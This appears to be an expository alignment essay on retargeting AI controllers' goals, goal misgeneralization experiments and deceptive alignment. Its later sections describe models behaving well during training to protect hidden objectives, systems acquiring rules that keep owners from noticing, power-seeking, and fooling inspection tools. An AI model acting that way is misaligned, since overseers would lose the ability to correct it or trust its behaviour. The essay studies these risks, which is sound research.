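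Bob's hour of planning is still a search, and his brain as a whole carries it out. The multiple-demand network is probably essential to this kind of thinking, but none of these studies shows that the network itself generates and compares the plans. Researchers have stimulated part of the network with magnetic pulses and found that this part strengthens whatever information is relevant to the task. The test for search described earlier requires altering a single predicted outcome, which would take much finer control than these pulses allow.

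## What it takes to change a controller's goal

A system is retargetable to the extent that someone can give it a new goal without making it less competent. People can apply the same skills to different goals, so someone who can plan an escape from prison can usually plan a way out of debt too. Developers want systems to be retargetable because they may find out only after training that a system is pursuing the wrong goal. To correct a controller of modules, they need to know where its goal is stored, but a controller without search may not store one anywhere.

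### Replacing the objective of a search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed a strategy called "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that training produces a general-purpose search inside a model, meaning a process that accepts many different objectives and returns a plan for each. It also assumes that the model develops an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends. Researchers with good enough tools for reading networks would then take three steps:

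1. Find the concept inside the model.
2. Find the search.
3. Make the concept the search's objective.

Wentworth argued that this would completely remove the problem of a model's internal objective differing from the one people intended, because they would set that objective directly, though they would still have to choose the right one. He didn't think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected that researchers would have to repeat the edit throughout training, while the search was still forming.

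The search may be hard to find, because we have very little idea what algorithms neural networks learn, and search algorithms seem much more varied than the usual examples (*Searching for Search*, 2022). Researchers who locate a network's goal must still work out how the network would encode the goal they want (*Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent*, 2024).

Even a successful edit might not preserve the model's competence. One commenter on Wentworth's proposal argued that a model with $10^{15}$ operations to spend can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, after heuristics have eliminated the rest. If those heuristics developed to serve the old goal, a new objective can only pick the best of the plans that remain. Another commenter noted that the chess program Stockfish could use its search to pursue a goal about the number of pawns, but its heuristics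 for recognizing winning moves would no longer help.

Wentworth replied that general methods can produce new heuristics. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide, and the same method works for any other destination. How much competence a model keeps when its goal changes therefore depends on how many of its heuristics are about its environment and how many are about its old goal.

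The discussion then turned to a system that sets subgoals and passes each to a search subroutine, much like a controller with a planning module. Wentworth had roughly this kind of system in mind. He would change only the objective of the outermost search, which could still call itself on smaller problems. The first commenter accepted that this might work.

But a control-only architecture has no search at the outermost level, because its controller supplies the subgoals by recognizing situations. If engineers changed the destination in its route planner, the robot would go to the new place once. The controller would then call the next module as before.

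### Retargetability without search

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, defined retargetability by how a decision rule's outcomes change with its parameters. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes, and let $f(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the rule leads to an outcome in $A$ when its parameters are $\theta$. The rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a single rearrangement $\phi$ of the parameters satisfies, for every $\theta$,

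$$f(B \mid \theta) < f(A \mid \theta) \;\implies\; f(A \mid \phi \cdot \theta) < f(B \mid \phi \cdot \theta).$$

In other words, whenever the rule favors $A$, rearranging its parameters in this way makes it favor $B$.

Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach an apple or a cherry. Here $A$ contains only the ghost, and $B$ contains the two fruits. Suppose the rule picks the outcome with the highest utility, and the utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the apple and 0 for the cherry. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry makes the rule pick the cherry. The same swap works whenever the ghost has the highest utility, so the rule is retargetable from the ghost to the fruit.

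Turner and Tadepalli compare it with three other rules:

| Rule | How it decides | Retargetable from ghost to fruit? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | Picks the outcome with the highest utility | Yes |
| Numerical | Reads a number from 1 to 6; picks the ghost if it is 1 and fruit otherwise | Yes, by swapping 1 with 2 |
| Random | Picks each outcome equally often | Yes, because it never favors the ghost |
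| Stubborn | Always picks the ghost | No |

The numerical rule is a single if-statement, so retargetability in this sense doesn't require search. The definition is also weaker than what Wentworth needs, because the random rule satisfies it even though no choice of parameters would send Pac-Man to the cherry in particular.

Turner and Tadepalli wanted to show that retargetability can be dangerous. They prove that if a rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$, then at least as many rearrangements of any parameters favor $B$ as favor $A$. For example, three different utilities have six arrangements, and the maximizing rule picks fruit in four of them. An agent that stays active can usually reach many more outcomes than one that has shut down. Retargetable decision-makers therefore tend to stay active and keep their options open, which Turner and Tadepalli call seeking power. Krakovna and Kramar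 (2023) argue in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that, under some simplifying assumptions, such incentives are still likely in trained agents.

In Turner and Tadepalli's main application, $\theta$ is a reward function and the decision rule is the whole training process. A finished controller might be impossible to redirect even though the process that produced it could easily train another with a different goal. Training has limits too. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so rewards in other rooms can't affect what it learns.

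### From saving time to saving energy

Engineers who want to redirect a control-only architecture have four things they can change:

| Change | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Goal input | Switches between goals that the controller learned to serve | Has no reliable effect if the input never varied in training |
| Module settings | Makes a module do its job differently | Doesn't change which module the controller calls |
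| Set of modules | Adds or removes an ability | The controller may never call a new module |
| Weights | Can change any of the controller's rules | Requires retraining, which may damage other skills |

Suppose a delivery robot can take a hill road or a valley road, and can drive fast or slowly:

| Plan | Minutes | Energy (watt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Hill road, fast | 10 | 90 |
| Hill road, slow | 16 | 60 |
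| Valley road, fast | 14 | 70 |
| Valley road, slow | 22 | 40 |

Training rewarded the robot for saving time, so it takes the hill road fast. Its owners now want it to save energy, which means taking the valley road slowly.

If the controller searches, it compares the four plans by their predicted minutes. The owners can have it compare them by predicted energy instead, without changing any of its modules. This works only if its model of the world predicts energy use, which it may never have learned to do. The new score also needs a large penalty for undelivered parcels. Staying at the depot uses no energy, so a controller that minimized only energy would never deliver a parcel if staying put were one of its candidate plans.

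A control-only architecture might have a rule such as "with a parcel on board, take the hill road fast". If training included both goals and an input that told the controller which one applied, the owners could change the input. If it didn't, they could limit the driving module's speed. The robot would then take the hill road slowly and use 60 watt-hours instead of 90. To reach the minimum of 40, the controller would need a new routing rule.

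The owners might also add a module that recovers energy while coasting downhill. With it, the hill road would take 18 minutes and use 35 watt-hours. A searcher could use the module once its model could predict the results. The control-only controller would not use it until someone changed the rule, unless it had learned to read descriptions of its modules, as some orchestrators seem to have.

An engineer can rewrite one readable rule by hand, but a learned controller may have thousands of rules spread through its weights. If it scores modules by the total time remaining, those scores contain no information about energy. To make it save energy instead, the owners would have to retrain it on trips scored by energy use, although they could leave the driving modules frozen.

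Until they do, the controller's rigidity at least prevents anyone from accidentally making it stay at the depot by changing a single score. But retraining it with the same faulty score could still teach it to stay there.

### Editing a network that solves mazes

Researchers have partly redirected a network without knowing whether it searches. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves through mazes to reach cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When it is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

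Which path the network takes depends partly on the maze. The researchers used three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers found 11 that mark the location of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from another maze. The network's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

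They then tried to send the network to places of their choosing. Changing a single number out of 32,768 was often enough to make it go toward the corresponding part of the maze. They measured how well this worked by taking an average of the probabilities of the $n$ moves on the direct path to the target:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)^{1/n}.$$

In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average over all possible targets was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. These figures describe a typical move, not the share of successful trips. If each move on a ten-move path had a probability of 0.647, the network would complete the path without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, or about 2.6% at 0.695. It could still reach the target after a detour.

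The edits worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner, and in larger mazes. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that the researchers didn't find.

They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's internal numbers with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the network to that corner, while subtracting it did nothing.

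These experiments show that a network can be partly retargetable even when nobody has found a search in it. It is less clear that they changed the network's goal. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, and marking a false location may only mislead it about where the cheese is. Similarly, giving a delivery robot the wrong address could send it across town, but wouldn't make it save energy instead of time.

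*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes an attempt to redirect an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The author trained probes to predict the agent's next achievements and other likely subgoals from its internal numbers. These probes did no better than probes given only the agent's observations, and steering the agent with the first set didn't change what it pursued. The metacontroller's frozen model was easier to steer, perhaps because it had learned to imitate experts with many different subgoals.

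Changing the Craftax agent's weights worked better. The author retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights made the original agent perform as well as the retrained copies. When it received weights for two goals at once, it generally pursued both.

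The author concluded that the agent has reflexes for particular goals rather than long-term reasoning that could serve any goal. This method still requires retraining, because the new weights come from retrained copies. But it suggests that changing a controller's goal might require changing only a small part of its network, at least if the new goal uses skills the controller already has.

### LeCun's configurator

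Engineers don't need to look for a goal inside a network if they design a separate place for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture of this kind in 2022. As Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains, it has six modules:

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world.
- **The world model** predicts what would follow from a sequence of actions.
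- **The cost module** scores the predicted states, with a lower cost being better.
- **The actor** looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost and carries out the first action.
- **Short-term memory** keeps track of states and their costs.
- **The configurator** sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

The configurator is a controller in front of a built-in planner. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, LeCun suggested that it might only set the weights $w_i$ on a few basic costs $c_i$, so that the actor minimizes

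$$C = \sum_i w_i c_i.$$

The delivery robot's owners could then move it gradually from saving time to saving energy. If each minute has a weight of 4 and each watt-hour a weight of 1, the four plans in the earlier table have weighted totals of 130, 124, 126 and 128. The planner would choose the hill road at slow speed, which has the lowest total. This plan is a compromise, neither the fastest nor the most energy-efficient, and nobody would have to write a rule for it.

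However, something still has to choose the weights. The configurator could search for good ones or, like a control-only architecture, learn which weights suit which task. Meta AI's description leaves open how to build and train the configurator, and *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) cites the criticism that it remains underspecified. *Safety Implications* points out that the configurator is also the only way people could change the agent's motivation.

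Byrnes mainly criticizes the costs themselves. LeCun wants to hard-wire the basic drives, such as hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that each of these could give an agent a reason to escape human control. For example, an agent that dislikes running out of power has a reason to secure a supply that people can't cut off.

LeCun also suggests drives for kindness, such as taking pleasure in people's joy, but Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to specify them. If the agent relied on a network trained on human ratings to detect joy, it might look for situations that produce high ratings without benefiting anyone, such as keeping people on drugs so that they continually praise it. The configurator can change the balance between the drives, but this won't help if none of them matches what people want.

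Researchers have since built parts of the design. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a world model that learned from more than a million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot video. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and place objects, with an image of the desired result as the goal. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) explains that planners of this type try to reduce the distance between the predicted result and the goal. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

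A later driving system is much faster. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) reports that it can compare 256 possible trajectories in 0.8 seconds. For goals about 20 meters away, it got to within 4.0 meters on average, or 2.8 meters when it compared 8,192 trajectories.

People can give either system a new destination or result to aim for without retraining it. But people supplied the robot arms' goals as images, and the driving system's goals came from recordings of what happened next, so these experiments didn't test a configurator that chooses its own goals.

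### Built-in and learned optimization

One reader in the discussion *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* called LeCun's agent "an optimizer by design". Built-in optimization of this kind does not count as mesa-optimization, a term from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. The paper is ambiguous about a hand-written search with a learned objective, but one of its authors said in a discussion that systems with hard-coded optimization are not mesa-optimizers.

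Programmers who write a planner know which part of it holds the objective, so they can try to train that part directly toward the goal they want. If training produced the planner, they first have to work out which of its many weights represent the objective.

Training might produce another optimizer even in a system with a built-in planner. Some commenters on *Safety Implications* thought this less likely in LeCun's design because the system already has an optimizer. Another commenter replied that each module has its own job and might do it better by optimizing something.

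The essay also warns that the world model or the configurator might learn a policy of its own, especially if engineers train all the modules together. Suppose the delivery robot's world model learned to predict a breakdown whenever the robot took the valley road. If the planner's objective penalizes breakdowns heavily, the robot would stay on the hill road even after its owners changed the weights to favor energy. Changing the objective would not fully change the system's behavior.

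### Systems that accept any objective

A search that accepts any objective also creates a problem for the definition of a mesa-optimizer. When Wentworth described a system that passes subgoals to a search subroutine, a commenter asked what its mesa-objective would be.

Arguably, a system doesn't need a permanent goal to count as an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, and it works on whatever function an engineer gives it. By the same reasoning, a language model that searches for a good answer to a prompt is an optimizer while it is searching, even if it pursues a different goal in the next conversation.

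The opposing view is that this confuses a general procedure with the specific one produced by fixing its objective. Let $G(f, o)$ be a procedure that improves $f$ according to an objective $o$. While $o$ is left open, $G$ has no objective. Fixing $o$ gives a more specific procedure, $G_o(f)$, which does have one. Engineers normally fix the objective for a whole training run, so it makes sense to speak of the base objective. On this view, a mesa-optimizer must also have an objective that stays the same, and GPT-4 isn't one because its objective changes with the prompt.

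On the first view, the orchestrator that compared three plans for a table of companies is a mesa-optimizer while it is comparing them. On the second view, it has no mesa-objective because its criterion came from the user.

The second view fits the original concern better, because an objective that lasts for only one request is less likely to cause the same kind of harm in many situations. But a system that accepts any objective can still have a persistent bias in how it interprets objectives, such as an orchestrator's tendency to use extra sub-agents, and changing the prompt may not remove that bias.

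In a modular system, the controller often supplies $o$. For example, a route planner that accepts any address has no destination until the controller gives it one. If the controller gives it only the addresses of customers waiting for parcels, the two together may have a stable objective, even though the destination changes with every trip. If the controller sends it to a charging station, a museum and a farm for unrelated reasons, each trip has an objective but the system as a whole may not.

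## How a controller without search can be pseudo-aligned

A control-only architecture has no mesa-objective, so by the 2019 definition it cannot be pseudo-aligned. But it can do well in training and then competently do the wrong thing elsewhere, as the red-seeking lander does. Barnett wanted researchers to treat misaligned mesa-optimizers as a special case of this wider failure, now usually called goal misgeneralization.

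### A definition based on behavior

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the failure without mentioning a model's internals. A model misgeneralizes its goal in a new setting if three conditions hold:

1. It is capable of the intended goal there, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well.
2. Its behavior doesn't fit the intended goal.
3. Its behavior does fit some other goal.

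The model doesn't need to represent that other goal or search for ways to reach it. The capability condition excludes systems that simply break.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a statistical version. They take the path $\tau$ that a system follows and compare two explanations of it. One is a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and the other is a mixture of fixed policies that pursue nothing in particular. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

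$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

In a small grid-world test, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that walked to where the goal used to be. It gave only 6.7% to a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation uses only the path a policy takes, so a list of if-statements could also count as an agent.

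These definitions cover control-only architectures, but they support weaker predictions than a mesa-objective does, because a goal inferred from a system's behavior in one setting may not fit its behavior in another.

### Three kinds of pseudo-alignment and their counterparts

Hubinger and colleagues divide pseudo-alignment into proxy, approximate and suboptimality alignment. Each has a counterpart in a controller without search, though some counterparts are closer than others.

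In proxy alignment, a mesa-optimizer pursues something that was correlated with the base objective in training. Suppose a cleaning robot's mesa-objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans well. Later it finds a better source, the soil in a potted plant. Another robot's mesa-objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor, so it scatters the dust again to keep sweeping.

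A controller without search can be pseudo-aligned if it chooses modules using a cue that merely accompanied success in training. For example, it might run the vacuum whenever loose brown material is in view. It would ruin a potted plant it passed, but it wouldn't look for plants or scatter dust to give itself more to clean. The bad cue only makes it respond wrongly to the situations it meets, whereas a system that searches can also create new opportunities to pursue its proxy.

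Bad cues may be common. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training favors proxies because they save a mesa-optimizer from having to work out at run time what leads to the base objective. A control-only architecture never works this out at run time, so it depends entirely on the cues selected during training.

Approximate alignment occurs when a model can't represent the base objective exactly and ends up with something close to it. In a controller without search, the counterpart is coarse routing. For example, a controller might treat every small object on the floor as the same category and vacuum it up, which works for crumbs but not for a dropped wedding ring. Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on whether the controller's network can distinguish rings from crumbs. If it can, and a little tuning would make the controller use the distinction, the capability condition holds.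 If it can't, the failure is one of competence.

In suboptimality alignment, the mesa-objective is bad, but some flaw in the optimizer makes it behave well. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence and mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. The robot cleans until it learns that this belief is false.

A controller without search has no such beliefs to correct, but the limits of its modules can similarly keep a harmful routine from causing harm in training. Suppose a robot's controller has learned to empty the dustbin through the nearest opening. In training, the arm module can't open windows, so the nearest usable opening is always the garbage chute. An engineer then installs an arm module that can open windows, and the robot starts emptying its bin into the street, even though the controller hasn't changed. Engineers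 who upgrade modules therefore need to test the controller again, even if each new module works perfectly.

### Coins, spheres and keys

The main experiments use agents that learned by reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues designed the tests with coins and keys, and Shah and colleagues reported the ones with spheres and monsters:

| Task | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
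|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right end of the level | The coin can be anywhere | Ran to the right end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Colored spheres | A partner visits the spheres in the right order | The partner visits them in a wrong order | Followed the partner and lost points |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected surplus keys before opening the last chest |
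| Apples and monsters | Episodes last 25 steps | Episodes last 200 steps | Kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone |

CoinRun is a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. When the coin was moved, the agent was still just as good at jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it was mostly hitting the coin by accident.

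Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training. Across 950 game images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

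The agent had apparently learned to move right, while its critic had learned to value being at the wall. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted the wrong behavior. None of this requires search. The agents were feedforward networks, so they couldn't build a plan over several moves as the Sokoban network does. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

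The maze network that Mini and colleagues edited also came from this study. Some of its channels track the cheese, which shows that an agent can have information about the intended target that doesn't always determine its route.

The sphere agent's inputs included the reward it had just received, so it had the information it needed to stop following a bad partner. It kept following anyway and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Part of its training had rewarded it for predicting where the partner was, though not for following. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This was an ordinary failure of competence, and the agent lost less reward that way than by skillfully following the wrong partner.

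Barnett first suggested the keys-and-chests task, in which each key opens one chest and only opening chests earns a reward. A controller could follow two rules: go to a key if there is one, and otherwise open a chest. With 5 keys and 10 chests, every key is useful. With 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are useless, but the controller still collects them all. The real agent sometimes tried to reach the icons of keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. This looks more like a response to the sight of keys than a plan for opening chests, although it doesn't rule out a plan for collecting keys.

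In the task with monsters, the agent created the unfamiliar situation itself by destroying all the monsters. Shields destroy monsters on contact, and monsters are nearly always around during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on short episodes never learned what to do once they were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

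### How often training has to separate the goals

More varied training can prevent these failures, and engineers can use it without knowing whether the system searches. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results.

Some other tasks need a larger share of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied this share in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized until the share reached about 10% in a cheese maze and in a version of keys and chests. In another maze, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough.

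Rare exceptions have little effect because they hardly change the average score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a policy that fails completely in 1% of levels loses at most 0.01 on average, and training may stop before it removes such a small loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore select levels by regret. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, its regret is

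$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

In the cheese maze, a policy that ignores cheese outside its usual place has high regret on exactly the levels that expose the problem, so the method trains it on those levels more often. Every version of the method tested in this maze prevented misgeneralization when those levels had a share of only 1%.

The method depends on knowing how well a perfect policy would do. In the keys and chests environment, one version had to estimate this from the agent's own best attempts, and it did worse than ordinary training. If the agent has never opened many chests in a level, its best attempts don't show that it could have. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have made a mistake.

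### Well-behaved parts and the whole system

Language models can misgeneralize from a few examples, without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model, ten conversations about evaluating an expression. In each one, the model had to ask for two unknown values before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked the user for the value of 6. It had learned to ask first and calculate afterwards.

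An orchestrator can make this kind of mistake with a whole team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single Claude models with teams of the same model on 12 tasks. In each task, behaving badly could help meet a business goal. Ten tasks asked for consulting proposals, one for a news recommender and one for software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. This table gives the effect of using a team on the ethics score, which runs from 0 to 1:

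| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

A language model produced the consulting scores by grading proposals against Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also gave the teams' proposals lower marks.

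Shen and colleagues traced much of the problem to how teams divide work. A manager splits the job into sub-tasks, and any constraint it leaves out of a sub-task tends to get lost. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics, while single agents saw the whole problem. Some team members raised concerns by email, but the others ignored them and then stopped writing to them.

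This is coarse routing on a larger scale. The manager keeps the part of the goal that fits into sub-tasks and loses the rest, even if no agent has a bad objective. But the managers were ordinary models given prompts, and training them as orchestrators might reduce the problem or make it worse. The newer model nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings, and the GPT models tested showed no consistent gap. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which reviews this study and others like it, notes that none of them establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

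Theoretical work shows that a system built from safe modules can still be unsafe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that can't reach a forbidden capability alone can reach it together, if it requires two other capabilities at once. For example, a module that can read customer records and another that can send email may both be harmless until a controller connects them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together. Both papers prove that this failure is possible, but they don't estimate how often it happens.

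A controller also chooses the order in which modules act, and that order can affect outcomes. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that outcomes changed dramatically when the same agents, with the same instructions to be fair, took their turns in a different order. A controller could therefore cause harm through its choice of order alone.

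### Whether search makes the failure worse

If Hubinger is right that dangerous competence probably needs optimization, and that a fixed switch is easy to inspect, controllers without search are a lesser problem. Demski, who considers equally effective systems equally concerning, replies in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that this would only make them easier to guard against, and would be no reason to leave them out of the problem.

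This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't explain how a controller would become equally effective at something nobody trained it to do. Demski himself asks why a network would memorize excellent strategies for an objective it never trained on. He also grants that without a represented goal, there is little reason to expect a system's errors to point in one direction.

Mistakes that all push in the same direction could add up to much more than mistakes in random directions. Suppose a controller makes 100 mistakes, and each moves some quantity, such as the money in an account, up or down by one unit. If the directions are random, the quantity typically ends up about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ units from where it started, compared with 100 units if every mistake goes the same way.

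Recent evidence suggests that errors can line up more easily than Demski's argument implies. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 simple maze agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 combinations, including colors and shapes that it had never seen. Nothing in training determined what the agents should do. The researchers gave each object a score $v$ for each agent and modeled the choice as

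$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}.$$

The model requires consistent preferences, so an agent that prefers a cross to a ring and a ring to a diamond should prefer the cross to the diamond even more strongly. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the other pairs.

The pattern seems to come mostly from shared features, especially shape, which usually influenced the choice more than color did, so it doesn't show that the agents store a ranking. A controller could get the same result if many of its rules relied on one cue. For example, fifty rules that respond to redness would all err by pursuing red things, even if the controller represented no goal. Still, choosing between two objects in a small maze is a single kind of decision, which is very different from making many kinds of decisions that all serve one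 harmful end.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from a first round of training persisted after a second round with a different target. Retraining a controller on a new goal may therefore leave some of its old behavior in place.

The two sides also disagree about how far competence generalizes. In the dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one participant imagines an AI that completes a six-month research project but never considers hacking a server to get more computing power. It knows how to do so, but its planning covers only the methods it learned for research. The other participant replies that research constantly requires finding missing knowledge and using it in a plan, so a system that had learned to do this thousands of times would probably not limit its planning to those methods.

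The dialogue ends without agreement. For modular systems, the reply is strongest when the controller has to invent new approaches. If the controller only recognizes familiar stages of a project and calls a planner for each one, the planner could be very inventive within a stage without planning the whole project. This limits the damage the planner can do, and probably also what it can achieve.

### Deceptive alignment

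Hubinger and colleagues consider one form of pseudo-alignment especially dangerous. A deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer behaves well in training because good behavior protects its real objective. They set three conditions:

1. Its objective extends beyond the next change to its parameters.
2. It can model the fact that training is selecting it by some base objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
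3. It expects the threat of modification to end.

In their example, an agent runs through a small grid five times, and only the first two runs are training. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent can reach B more often by going to A in both training runs, because training then doesn't change its objective and it can go to B in the other three. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once.

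To work this out, the agent needs B as a fixed target and separate knowledge of how training works. Demski considers this separation critical because learning more about training can raise the agent's score while its goal stays wrong. The agent could then calculate its plan without search.

A control-only architecture that maps situations to modules cannot derive "A now, for the sake of B later". It could contain the rules "go to A during training" and "go to B afterwards", but training would never have rewarded the rule about B. The controller might acquire such a rule by accident, for example if a supervisor was always present and training never tested how the controller behaved without one. This would look like a sudden betrayal, but the controller wouldn't adapt the rule if the supervisors changed their schedule, and it wouldn't try to hide it.

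Deceptive alignment can still arise if a module searches. Suppose an orchestrator calls a large language model that already has a lasting objective and understands how AI training works. Engineers usually freeze such modules while they train the orchestrator, so the training can't change the module's weights. But the orchestrator learns to stop calling modules that produce bad results. A module that could predict this would have a reason to perform well until the orchestrator's training ended. Hubinger and colleagues mention a related threat in a footnote, which is that training might never select the mesa-optimizer.

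Deception could also arise in a controller whose rules depend on its own results. Hubinger worried more about this kind of feedback than about a fixed switch. For example, a delivery robot might use its planner every night to rewrite the controller's rules so that it scores better the next day. The controller only looks up rules during the day, so a researcher who read them on any one day would find no search. Over a month, though, the system searches by comparing possible rules, keeping the best and carrying its notes forward. If the planner's criterion differs from what the owners want, the system might come to include rules that keep the owners from noticing the difference.

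### Choosing how to inspect a controller

No single method suits all these cases:

| Case | Useful inspection |
|---|---|
| Short, fixed list of rules | Read the rules, then run them where the cue and the intended target are in different places |
| Control-only network | Change one cue at a time and compare many choices; use regret to find revealing situations |
| Separate objective without search | Find the objective, alter it, and check whether many different choices change together |
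| Module that searches | Record the goals it receives; look for a lasting objective of its own and alter its predicted outcomes |
| Rules that change with results | Examine the process that rewrites them, and test the system over many rounds |
| Several well-behaved modules | Test the whole system in different orders, and check which constraints each sub-task includes |

For a control-only network, behavioral tests are much more useful than looking for a stored goal, because the network cannot recognize a test and act differently. The tests are least reliable for a system that might be deceptively aligned, since it would behave well in any test it recognized, so researchers have to look inside it. Shah and colleagues caution that this might fail too, because penalizing signs of deception could produce a model that also deceives the inspection tools.

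Developers of language-model agents sometimes use a process reward model to grade intermediate steps as well as the final answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. In the example of the agent that collected too many keys, picking up a key is usually a sensible step, so a grader given only that step would probably approve it. To catch the mistake, the grader would have to compare the number of keys with the number of chests.
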